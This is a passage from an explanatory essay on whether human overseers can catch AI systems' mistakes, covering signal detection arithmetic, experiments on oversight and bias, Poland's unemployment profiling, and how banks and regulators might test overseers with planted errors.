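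This reply answers the accusation of delay fairly well, at least for Europe, but it is a weaker defence of ALTAI itself. Von der Leyen promised a law a year before the final list appeared, so one was probably coming anyway, and nobody can say how different it would have been without the list. The reply also doesn't address the years in between, when a company could call its AI trustworthy based on answers that no outsider had seen. Because the Act also relies mostly on self-assessment, Edelman's warning applies to it as much as to the checklist.

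The law can change how seriously managers take the questions. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often cite regulation, including rules not yet in force, to win staff and money for responsible AI work. An engineer who wants to test a stop button can now cite Article 14 of the Act as well as a voluntary list, although a manager can answer that the article won't apply to the company's recruitment software until December 2027.

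## Can a person in the loop catch the machine's mistakes?

A person who reviews an AI system's outputs will catch some of its mistakes but will also overturn some correct outputs. If the system is already accurate, the reviewer can overturn more correct outputs than wrong ones. In experiments, people have tended to improve a system's results when they were better at the task than the system, and to worsen them when they weren't. An organisation could therefore truthfully tick every oversight box in ALTAI and still get worse decisions than the software would have made alone.

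### Hits, misses and false alarms

A loan officer can accept or overturn a system's recommendation, which may be right or wrong. Overturning a wrong recommendation is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Overturning a right recommendation is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct acceptance. These categories come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting an aircraft on a noisy radar screen, while an overseer has to spot errors.

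Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight can't be effective unless people detect errors reliably. They use signal detection theory to separate two things that affect detection. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how much evidence they need before they report an error. A reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would catch half of the system's errors but would have no sensitivity, because they would also overturn half of its correct recommendations.

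Organisations that want better oversight need to know whether they are changing how suspicious reviewers are or how well reviewers can tell errors from correct outputs. If a bank warns its officers about automation bias, they may simply become more suspicious of everything, and so catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. To make them better at telling the two apart, the bank probably has to give them better information, more time or more skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists obstacles to noticing the relevant cues, including badly designed interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation and training.

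Unfairness is harder to detect than a wrong prediction. As Langer and colleagues point out, someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Even then, a single case may not reveal the problem. A loan officer can check whether one refusal makes sense, but can't tell from it whether the bank refuses women more often than men with the same income.

### When review reduces the number of errors

Suppose the decision is yes or no, so overturning a wrong output always makes it right, and suppose all errors are equally bad. Let *p* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. The overseer overturns a share *h* of the wrong outputs (hits) and a share *f* of the right ones (false alarms).

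Without review, the error rate is *p*. With review, two kinds of error remain: the wrong outputs that the overseer missed, *p*(1 − *h*), and the right outputs that the overseer spoiled, *f*(1 − *p*). Their sum is smaller than *p* only if

*h* × *p* > *f* × (1 − *p*)

In other words, the overseer has to fix more outputs than they spoil.

If a system assesses 1,000 loan applications and gets 5% of them wrong, it makes 50 wrong recommendations. A loan officer who catches 60% of those corrects 30 and leaves 20. But if the same officer also overturns 10% of the 950 correct recommendations, that adds 95 new errors. The bank ends up with 115 errors instead of 50, even though the officer caught most of the system's mistakes.

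This system makes 19 right recommendations for every wrong one. For the officer's overrides to correct as many mistakes as they introduce, the officer has to be 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. The officer in the example is only six times as likely.

This gets harder as the system gets more accurate. The table shows how the same officer, with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, affects 1,000 decisions by systems of different accuracy. The last column shows the highest false alarm rate at which an officer who catches 60% of errors would do no net harm.

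| System's error rate | Errors without review | Errors caught | Errors created | Errors with review | Highest harmless false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 80 | 160 | 15% |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 90 | 130 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 95 | 115 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 99 | 103 | 0.6% |

This officer is useful as long as the system gets more than about 14% of cases wrong. If the bank buys a more accurate model, the officer can start doing more harm than good while being just as careful as before. The officer may also become less careful, since it is hard to keep looking closely after 200 correct recommendations in a row.

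The officer could do better by intervening less. The usual version of signal detection theory assumes that the evidence of error follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right recommendations and one for wrong ones. On that assumption, an officer with this sensitivity would make the fewest errors on the 5% system by overturning only the recommendations that look most clearly wrong. They would catch about 12% of the wrong recommendations and overturn about 0.4% of the right ones, which leaves 47 errors instead of 50. They would also overturn only 1% of all recommendations, so anyone who looked only at that figure would think they were rubber-stamping.

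### When one mistake is worse than the other

Some errors are usually worse than others, and this can reverse the result, so each side of the inequality has to be multiplied by how bad its error is. Suppose a radiologist reviews 1,000 chest X-rays that a system has marked as clear, and 50 of them show disease. With the loan officer's hit and false alarm rates, the radiologist finds 30 cases of disease that the system missed and sends 95 healthy people for a needless follow-up scan. The review is worthwhile if missing a disease is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a needless scan, which is surely true for a serious disease.

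Suppose instead that the radiologist reviews 1,000 X-rays that the system has marked as showing disease, 50 of them wrongly. At the same rates as before, the radiologist spares 30 healthy people a follow-up but sends 95 ill people home, so the hospital would be much better off without the review. It could get most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm by letting one radiologist add a finding but requiring a second opinion to remove one.

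The calculation also assumes that the overseer can only accept or overturn an output. A loan officer who is unsure can often phone the applicant and ask for a missing payslip. A false alarm then causes a day's delay rather than a wrong decision, so the officer can be much more suspicious. An organisation that wants its overseers to speak up could start by reducing the consequences of their false alarms.

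### Professionals with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the larger experiments on whether overseers correct discrimination, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

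The applicants were real people. Earlier, 528 members of the public had spent five minutes adding up numbers, as a stand-in for job performance, and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers trained models on these results. Their "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality, while their "generic" AI used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. About a third of the professionals got advice from the fair AI, a third got it from the generic AI, and the rest got none. The researchers told AI users which kind they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

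The warning made no measurable difference to how closely the professionals followed each AI. They slightly favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

However, the professionals did not follow either AI very closely. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than by guessing. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, but those with an AI earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The AI Act mentions automation bias, and *Automation Bias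 in the AI Act* by Laux and Ruschemeier examines the legal implications, but Article 14 contains no similar warning about algorithm aversion.

So these overseers deferred to the AI too little to benefit from its accuracy but enough to adopt its discrimination. One would expect this from people with low sensitivity, who change some of the machine's outputs but are not much good at choosing which ones.

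This result is less surprising because the researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. Following even the discriminatory AI would usually have earned them more than their own choices, so they had a financial reason not to correct it. Recruiters in a real company often have a similar reason, so this doesn't make the experiment unrealistic, but it means the experiment tested whether people would correct a known bias against their financial interest. On the whole, the professionals didn't compensate for the generic AI's bias, even though the researchers had told them about it.

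Interviews with 13 of the participants support this finding. These participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

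Generalising from one experiment with made-up jobs and loans would be risky. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study recruitment, write that few evaluations so far compare the fairness of people, AI and the two together in hiring. Researchers have much more evidence about accuracy.

### What over a hundred experiments found about accuracy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and an AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave its input first and a person made the final decision, much as when there is a human in the loop.

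On average, people did better with an AI than without one, by 0.64 standard deviations, which is medium to large by the usual conventions. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. So adding an AI will probably help a hospital that already employs radiologists, but adding a radiologist to a good AI may not improve the results.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, adding the AI improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person worsened its results by 0.54 standard deviations.

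Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In one task, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, people classified pictures of birds. The AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%.

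The two AIs were equally accurate, so people had the same share of mistakes to find in each task. With the hotel reviews, they introduced more mistakes than they corrected. With the birds, the error rate fell from 27% to 10%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, and more if they introduced any. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. A person who can't tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging whether the AI was right to label a review fake.

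This is awkward for oversight rules, because organisations usually buy AI for tasks where they expect it to do better than their staff. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that the people whose imperfections the system should overcome end up overseeing it. The experiments stop in mid-2023, and AI has become far more capable since, so more tasks probably now resemble the hotel review task than the bird task.

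Two popular remedies, explaining the AI's output and showing how confident it was, made no significant difference on average. An organisation that adds both and describes them as support for the overseer shouldn't assume that the overseer now catches more errors.

The average may not apply to all human oversight, because results varied enormously between experiments, many participants were students or online workers with no expertise in the task, and the tasks may not resemble real workplaces. The researchers also mostly measured accuracy and similar outcomes. A benefits office may want a person involved so that claimants can explain themselves to somebody, even if this makes the decisions no more accurate. But it should not then claim, without evidence, that the person also makes the system safer.

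### Text and agents

Most of these experiments asked people to choose from a fixed set of options, but a person overseeing a language model often has to check a page of text. They can correct one sentence and leave the rest, so they can help in more ways than by answering yes or no. In the experiments where people created something, such as a text or an image, a person and a machine together did slightly better than whichever of them did best alone. This gain was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance, but the difference between it and the losses on decision tasks was statistically significant.

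Applying the findings to agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, takes more guesswork. Suppose an agent gets one step in 1,000 wrong and a person has to approve each step. If approving a wrong step is as bad as rejecting a right one, then for the reviews to do as much good as harm, that person would have to be 999 times as likely to reject a wrong step as a right one, and hardly anybody could keep that up hour after hour.

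Rejecting a harmless step usually does much less damage than approving a harmful one. The first may waste a minute, while approving a wrong payment may lose money for good. This is a strong argument for requiring human approval only at checkpoints, as Singapore's 2026 framework for agents recommends. At those points a false alarm does little damage compared with a miss, and there are few enough of them for the person to check each one properly. Checkpoints only help if the person can recognise a bad payment. If the agent has misread an invoice, its summary may look fine, and the person may need to see the invoice as well.

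### Why Polish clerks almost never said no

In 2014 Poland's public employment service began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. According to the AlgorithmWatch report *Poland*, software calculated the profile from 24 pieces of information. Eight, such as age, gender and disability, came from registration. The rest came from an interview in which the clerk had to fit each answer into a list. For example, the clerk had 22 options for recording what was keeping the person from returning to work. About 30% of people were assigned the third profile, for those with the most serious difficulties, and in practice job centres offered them little.

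The clerks had the final say, and early statistics indicate that they rejected the computer's choice in just under 1 in 100 cases.

That figure alone doesn't prove that the clerks failed, but Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to end up in the third profile. If at least one profile in five was wrong, an override rate of 1% means that clerks openly corrected at most 5% of the wrong ones.

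The clerks didn't think much of the software, so automation bias is not a convincing explanation. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch's explanation is that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each result and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned an override. Training them to be more sceptical would have achieved very little, because they were sceptical already.

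The override rate also leaves out some of what the clerks did. Using interviews, documents and statistics, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* that some clerks worked around the software without openly correcting it. A clerk could, for instance, choose interview answers that led to a different profile. AlgorithmWatch similarly reports that some decisions were adjusted to what the unemployed person expected, while in many areas the computer effectively decided. A workaround may have helped the unemployed person, but it left no record of a disagreement, so anyone who examined the logs would have concluded that the clerks and the computer nearly always agreed.

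Other institutions stopped the system. The Human Rights Commissioner took it to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set out in law which data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish the profiling by December 2019.

### False security and misplaced blame

Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on overseers. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that because the policies are assumed to work, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. An agency that might never get permission to let a dubious risk score decide who receives a benefit can get permission if the score officially only advises a clerk.

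Green's second claim is the more important, because without it a useless safeguard would only waste money. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, gives it some support by citing research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop, which can reassure them even if the human doesn't catch mistakes. But we can't tell how much harm this causes without knowing what governments would have done otherwise. Some might have dropped a bad algorithm, and others might have used it with no human involvement. In Poland, the clerks' nominal control didn't stop the auditors, the commissioner and the court from objecting, although the system ran for about five years first.

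The first claim also seems too strong as a general rule. The bird experiment shows that people can correct most of an AI's mistakes under the right conditions, and Laux notes that researchers still disagree about how serious biases such as automation bias are. Green's own remedy doesn't depend on oversight always failing. As Laux describes it, a government agency would have to justify in writing why it needs an algorithm and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, from new experiments if necessary. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which at present can simply assert that its clerks will catch the errors.

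A weak overseer can also do harm by taking the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by crumpling in a crash. The human operator of an automated system instead protects the technology and the company behind it, by absorbing the moral and legal responsibility.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which turned a minor incident into a partial meltdown. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to work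 it out from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogged filters that set off the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that they had less control than the public believed, while the designers and managers who had shaped the situation attracted less attention. She sees the same risk for the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver's job was to watch an automated system and take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, the driver faced a possible charge of vehicular manslaughter. The EDPS (2025) has since warned organisations not to use a human in the process to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

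Blame also affects how overseers behave. A Polish clerk expected trouble for overriding the computer, and so accepted nearly all of its outputs. A radiologist who expects a lawsuit for every missed tumour, but none for a needless scan, has a reason to overturn far too many results that show no tumour. Neither becomes better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. An organisation that punishes only one kind of mistake gets more of the other, and may then blame its staff for those mistakes too.

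### Designing for overseers who make mistakes

Laux accepts much of this criticism but wants to keep people in control. Borrowing from democratic theory, he suggests treating human overseers with the same distrust that democracies apply to officials. Democracies hold elections, divide power and let courts overrule governments in case officials are unwise or dishonest, and people can trust the institutions partly because of these safeguards.

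He distinguishes people who can change a decision before it takes effect, such as a loan officer, from people who can only correct it afterwards, such as an appeals panel or an auditor. Both may lack competence, and both may have the wrong incentives. He then proposes six principles, mainly for public bodies:

- Justification: an institution should show, ideally with tests, that its overseers can do the job.
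- Periodical mandates: auditors should rotate, so that they don't go easy on a client to keep its business.
- Collective decisions: several people should decide together, so that one person's bias or bad motive matters less.
- Limited competence of institutions: oversight bodies should check each other, and none should gather too much power.
- Justiciability and accountability: people should be able to appeal, and overseers might be liable if they fail through intent or negligence.
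- Transparency: the public should be able to learn how the oversight works, how well it performs and whether a human is really involved.

Some of these principles conflict. Auditors who rotate often have less time to learn how a system works. Liability could give careless overseers a reason to pay attention, but Elish's examples show that it could easily fall on someone who had little control. It would be fairer to hold overseers liable only if they had the time, information and authority to act. Laux is more confident that his principles would improve overseers' incentives than their competence. They would therefore suit the Polish job centres, where incentives were a large part of the problem, better than the hotel review experiment, where people weren't good at the task.

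Collective decisions are the easiest of the six to test against the loan example. Suppose two officers review every recommendation independently, and the bank overturns it only if both want to. Each officer catches 60% of the errors and raises false alarms on 10% of the correct recommendations. Together they catch 36% of the errors and wrongly overturn 1% of the correct recommendations. The bank ends up with about 42 errors, compared with 115 with one officer and 50 with none. If either officer could overturn a recommendation alone, there would be about 189.

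Laux argues that two people nearly always judge little better than one, and that the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches should therefore require a third person if it is meant to increase competence. In the loan example, two officers are enough if they must agree before they intervene. But the calculation assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. Two colleagues with the same training, looking at the same screen, will often be wrong about the same applications, so the second adds much less.

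Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether people should always be able to override a machine. According to Laux, Airbus let the flight system overrule the pilot to prevent human error, while Boeing let pilots overrule the system. During the negotiations on the AI Act, the European Parliament wanted to add that people should not interfere where this would increase the risks or make the system perform worse. The final Article 14 contains no such exception, although by the arithmetic above it would make sense for some systems.

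A less drastic option is to have people review only the cases where they are likely to help. Suppose the loan system can flag 100 of its 1,000 recommendations as doubtful, and these contain 30 of its 50 errors. An officer who reviews only those, with the same hit and false alarm rates as before, corrects 18 errors and introduces 7, leaving 39. The officer also has ten times as long for each one. This depends on the system flagging the recommendations that are most likely to be wrong, and the 20 errors among the 900 unreviewed recommendations remain.

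People are also more useful when they know something that the system doesn't. Some child welfare agencies give their call workers a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. At one agency, workers appropriately overrode the tool in most of the cases studied, and they avoided wrongly dismissing reports when the score underestimated the risk. They also reduced the disparities between groups that the algorithm would have produced on its own, because they considered more than the score. A caller's account of a frightened child, for example, may tell a worker more than the score does. A loan officer who sees only the system's recommendation and the data it used doesn't have this advantage.

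## How could anyone check that human oversight works?

An organisation can check that the right oversight arrangements exist, or it can give overseers some wrong outputs and count how many they catch. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare these two ways to test compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act and expect real tests to fall somewhere between them.

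The sample checklist has three items, taken almost directly from Article 14. An auditor confirms that the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to overtrust AI, that the overseer's training was good enough to understand what the system can and can't do, and that there is a stop button. An auditor could probably tick all three in an afternoon, and a loan officer who approves everything would pass. Longer checklists are only a limited help, because one can always add another item, such as a maximum shift length, and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

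Testing the overseers themselves gives much better evidence, but it takes people who know how to run experiments, and a result from a bank may not hold in a hospital. Organisations can't easily rely on published research either. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success.

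Langer and colleagues worry that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". The risk is greatest when a company justifies its oversight arrangements only afterwards, because it can nearly always argue that they were the best possible. Setting a pass mark in advance would prevent this.

They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test if the results are unclear. However, oversight that doesn't work can clearly pass the checklist, and then nobody would run the test. It may be better to use the checklist to rule out hopeless arrangements. If a loan officer has no way to change a decision, the bank doesn't need an experiment to know that the oversight fails.

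### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer must meet four conditions to be effective, and that meeting all four is enough. The conditions are causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the overseer can change the system or its effects. A loan officer has it if clicking "override" changes the letter the applicant receives. If a manager reverses every override, the officer has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". The bank can check whether the officer has causal power by following a few overrides through to the final decision.

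Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. The officer needs to see the applicant's payslips as well as the score, and to know where the system tends to go wrong and how to correct it. They don't need to understand everything about the model.

Self-control means that the officer can choose a course of action and carry it through. An officer may lack it if they are exhausted or if the job is too dull for anyone to concentrate on. An officer with fitting intentions wants to prevent harm to applicants and gives reasonable weight to other interests. A bonus for each completed file works against these intentions. A rule that officers must write a report after every override can also work against them, because an officer who doubts they can justify an override may just accept the recommendation.

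Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, shows how an employer can discourage careful oversight. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but their performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued more than accuracy, and many staff processed them without proper review.

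The EDPS adopts the four conditions but describes the third as "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate. This loses part of the original idea, since a tired officer may have permission to override the system and still not notice anything wrong.

Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. If they are right, a bank that gives an officer no way to see or correct an error can't fairly blame the officer for missing it. Oversight can be more or less effective, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how effective it must be, so anyone who designs a test has to decide.

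### Can anyone prove that an overseer is aware?

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier examine how an authority could enforce this. Awareness is a state of mind. Courts already judge states of mind, such as whether a killing was intentional, but in this case they would have to determine what an overseer, such as a loan officer, understood about their own psychology.

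Laux and Ruschemeier reject the argument that a warning in the manual is enough, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. In their view, that requirement means little if nobody assesses whether the warning made officers aware of the problem it describes.

An authority could look at behaviour instead, but one bad decision proves little. An officer who accepts a wrongful refusal may have trusted the machine too much, or may have misread the file and would have refused the loan anyway. Psychologists usually need many decisions made under experimental conditions to tell these causes apart. Recreating a bank's whole process for a court case would probably cost too much, and there is no standard test for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information officers received and check the time stamps on their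 decisions for signs of inattention.

The expert also has to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Out of ten men and ten women, the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's standard. But selecting one more woman would have closed the gap, and EU discrimination law relies less on such figures than on context. If the overseer accepts the list, an expert could hardly tell whether they did so out of automation bias or sound judgement.

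Proof that officers are aware of automation bias might be of little use. A bank that halves its officers' workload may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, and a warning that makes officers more aware may also make them too suspicious. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the bank controls the workload, yet Article 14 gives the duty only to the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26, on the competence and training of overseers, should be read as extending that duty to deployers, such as the bank.

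They suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test every oversight arrangement for automation bias, but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose the cost on all high-risk systems. Instead, they propose a checklist of known causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They also want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research, including research on other biases, so that the requirements can change with the evidence.

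### A test for a loan officer

Suppose a bank wants to know whether one of its loan officers can oversee a system that gets 5% of its recommendations wrong. The officer reviews 1,000 recommendations a month, which leaves just under ten minutes for each. The bank could plant known errors in the officer's normal work and count how many the officer catches.

The bank can define an error as a breach of its own lending rules, for example when the system counts a one-off bonus as monthly salary or treats a repaid debt as outstanding. Repayment is a poor guide because refused applicants never get the chance to repay, and someone who loses their job may default on a sensible loan. Two senior officers who haven't seen the system's recommendation should agree on the right answer. The planted errors should include both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, with roughly the same mix of obvious and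 subtle mistakes as the system makes.

If all errors are equally bad, an officer who catches 60% of the wrong recommendations does no net harm as long as they overturn at most 3.2% of the right ones. The bank could therefore require evidence that the officer catches more than 60% of the wrong recommendations and overturns fewer than 3% of the right ones. It should write down these pass marks, and what it will do if the officer fails, before the test starts.

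Ten planted errors are too few for a reliable test. An officer who catches only 60% of errors would, by luck, catch at least eight out of ten about one time in six. With 50 planted errors and a pass mark of 37, that officer would pass only about 3% of the time. To test for false alarms, the bank could include 400 correct recommendations and allow the officer to overturn at most six.

The table shows how three officers would do on the test. The last column assumes that luck on one part is unrelated to luck on the other.

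| Errors really caught | Right recommendations really overturned | Errors left per 1,000 (50 without review) | Chance of passing on detection | Chance of passing on false alarms | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 48.5 | 3% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2% | 34 | 33% | 31% | 10% |
| 80% | 1% | 19.5 | 89% | 89% | 79% |

The test is good at rejecting the officer in the first row, who barely improves on the system, but it also usually rejects the one in the second row, who removes about a third of the errors. To give the second officer an 80% chance of passing each part, the bank would need about 150 planted errors and 1,600 correct recommendations. A bank that can't run a test this large has to choose between passing some ineffective officers and failing some useful ones. For a safeguard that protects other people, it seems reasonable to fail some useful officers, as long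 as they get more support or a lighter workload rather than being dismissed.

The bank should plant the 50 errors gradually. Planting them all in one month would nearly double the share of wrong recommendations, and the officer might notice. At ten a month for five months, the share rises only from 5% to about 6%. The bank should also spread the errors across the day, including the last hour of a shift.

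To measure detection, the bank counts how many planted errors the officer overturned. To measure false alarms, it can take about 420 ordinary recommendations, of which around 400 should be right. The senior officers only have to recheck the ones the officer overturned, since accepting a recommendation can't be a false alarm. The bank should also give them some accepted ones, so that they can't guess what their colleague decided.

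Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often such tests are needed, or whether every system update or staff change should trigger one. The bank could repeat the test every year and whenever the model, the screen layout or the workload changes substantially. A more accurate model is a particularly good reason to retest, because the same officer may then create more errors than they fix.

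The four conditions can help explain a failure. The bank could give the officer similar files without any recommendation. If the officer misses the problems in those too, they probably lack knowledge or time. If they find the problems only when there is no recommendation, they may be relying on the system too much. An officer who does well in the morning and badly in the afternoon may be tired. If they say afterwards that they noticed an error but let it pass, the bank should look at its targets and at what happens to people who override the system.

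### The cost and ethics of planted errors

Other fields already check human work by planting cases with known answers. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images to measure how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories in the US must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't, or face sanctions. Yet *Handoff* found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents' work at leading AI companies, even though outside testers have planted failures to test the automated monitors there.

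If each of the 50 planted files takes three hours to build and check, the loan test might take 150 hours, or about four weeks of one person's work. The bank could reuse the files for other officers, although officers might tell each other about them. It could also spread 50 planted errors over ten officers. This would take much less work than planting 50 for each officer and would give a rough idea of how well the team does, but five errors each are too few to show which officers are struggling.

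The EDPS's May 2026 checklist recommends planting anomalies regularly, but only when they don't affect individuals or harm the operators' performance. A bank that plants cases should therefore invent the applicants or disguise old files, and block any decision before it reaches a real person. It also has to stop the officer from running a credit check on someone who never applied. If officers normally phone applicants with questions, a member of the test team has to answer the calls.

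The officers also deserve some protection. It would be fair to tell them that the bank plants errors, without saying when, and to agree with them beforehand on how it may use the results. Airport screeners learn immediately whether they found or missed the fictitious item, so the airport system also works as training. If the bank used the results mainly to punish people, officers would have a reason to overturn anything that looked like a test.

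Even a well-run test probably overstates how well the overseer catches errors. *Handoff* notes that reviewers behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The bank can also plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, so an officer who finds every double-counted bonus may still miss a fault that nobody at the bank has thought of. The bank needs a separate check of its overall figures to detect unfairness between groups, which this test does not cover.

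### What the logs can and can't show

Logs are much easier to obtain, because the bank already has them. But override rates are easy to misread. VioGén, for example, is a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS describes an audit which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. This could mean that officers rarely thought for themselves, or that the system was usually right.

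Two loan officers could have the same override rate but very different results. Each reviews 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and overrides 50, a rate of 5%. One overrides exactly the wrong ones and leaves no errors. The other picks 50 at random, fixes two or three errors and creates about 47, so the bank ends up with around 95 errors.

The override rate is more useful when the bank also knows how often the system is wrong, because a very low rate limits how many errors an officer can have corrected, as with the Polish clerks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) goes further and says that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero isn't reviewing. Over thousands of cases this is a reasonable suspicion, though the person may be reading carefully and missing every error. Over 50 cases it would be unfair, because if the system gets 1% wrong, there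 is a 61% chance that none of the 50 contains an error.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends examining the quality of overrides and whether reviewers could actually change outcomes. This requires someone to recheck the cases.

An auditor can use review times to detect bad oversight, but not to prove that oversight is good. An officer who approves a twenty-page application in four seconds hasn't read it, but one who takes ten minutes may have read it closely or been doing something else. If a bank sets a minimum review time, its officers may simply wait until that time has passed before approving.

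Rechecking a sample of real decisions is more realistic than planting errors, but it takes a lot of work. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. At that rate, the bank would recheck 100 of 1,000 recommendations, and only about five of those would be wrong, far too few to estimate an officer's detection rate. To find 50 errors, the bank would have to recheck about 1,000 files. The EDPS also warns that sampling comes too late to prevent harm and can miss errors in the cases nobody checks.

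The most informative log would show what the officer thought before seeing the recommendation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes recording this first judgement. If officers often start with the right answer and then switch to the system's wrong one, the bank has fairly direct evidence of automation bias. But officers would have to assess the whole application themselves, which loses most of the time the system saves. A bank could limit this to a small random sample of cases.

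### What regulators have asked for

The EDPS has come closer than most regulators to asking for measurements. Its May 2026 checklist for EU institutions includes performance indicators such as the error detection rate, a record of how accurately and quickly operators respond to planted anomalies, and regular tests of the decisions they make without the system. It also includes a maximum workload per shift and a review of the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes. But it sets no pass marks, and the EDPS says it isn't a formal compliance tool. In its 2025 paper, the EDPS called for standard ways to measure oversight, which suggests it didn't think adequate ones existed yet.

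The Dutch data protection authority wrote in its draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. By July 2025 the authority had developed guidelines to promote meaningful intervention, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

In the UK, the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO concluded that many employers who automate recruitment probably make decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that they don't always realise this. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies its draft guidance on automated decisions, also cites evidence that organisations apply human involvement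 inconsistently.

That inconsistency can occur within a single recruitment round. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with one click because of a low automated score. An employer that tested its managers only on shortlisted candidates would conclude that they review applications carefully. It would have to plant errors among the low scores too, for example by giving a well-qualified invented candidate a bad score and checking whether anyone opens the file.

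## What does a stop button require, and when can a system be stopped?

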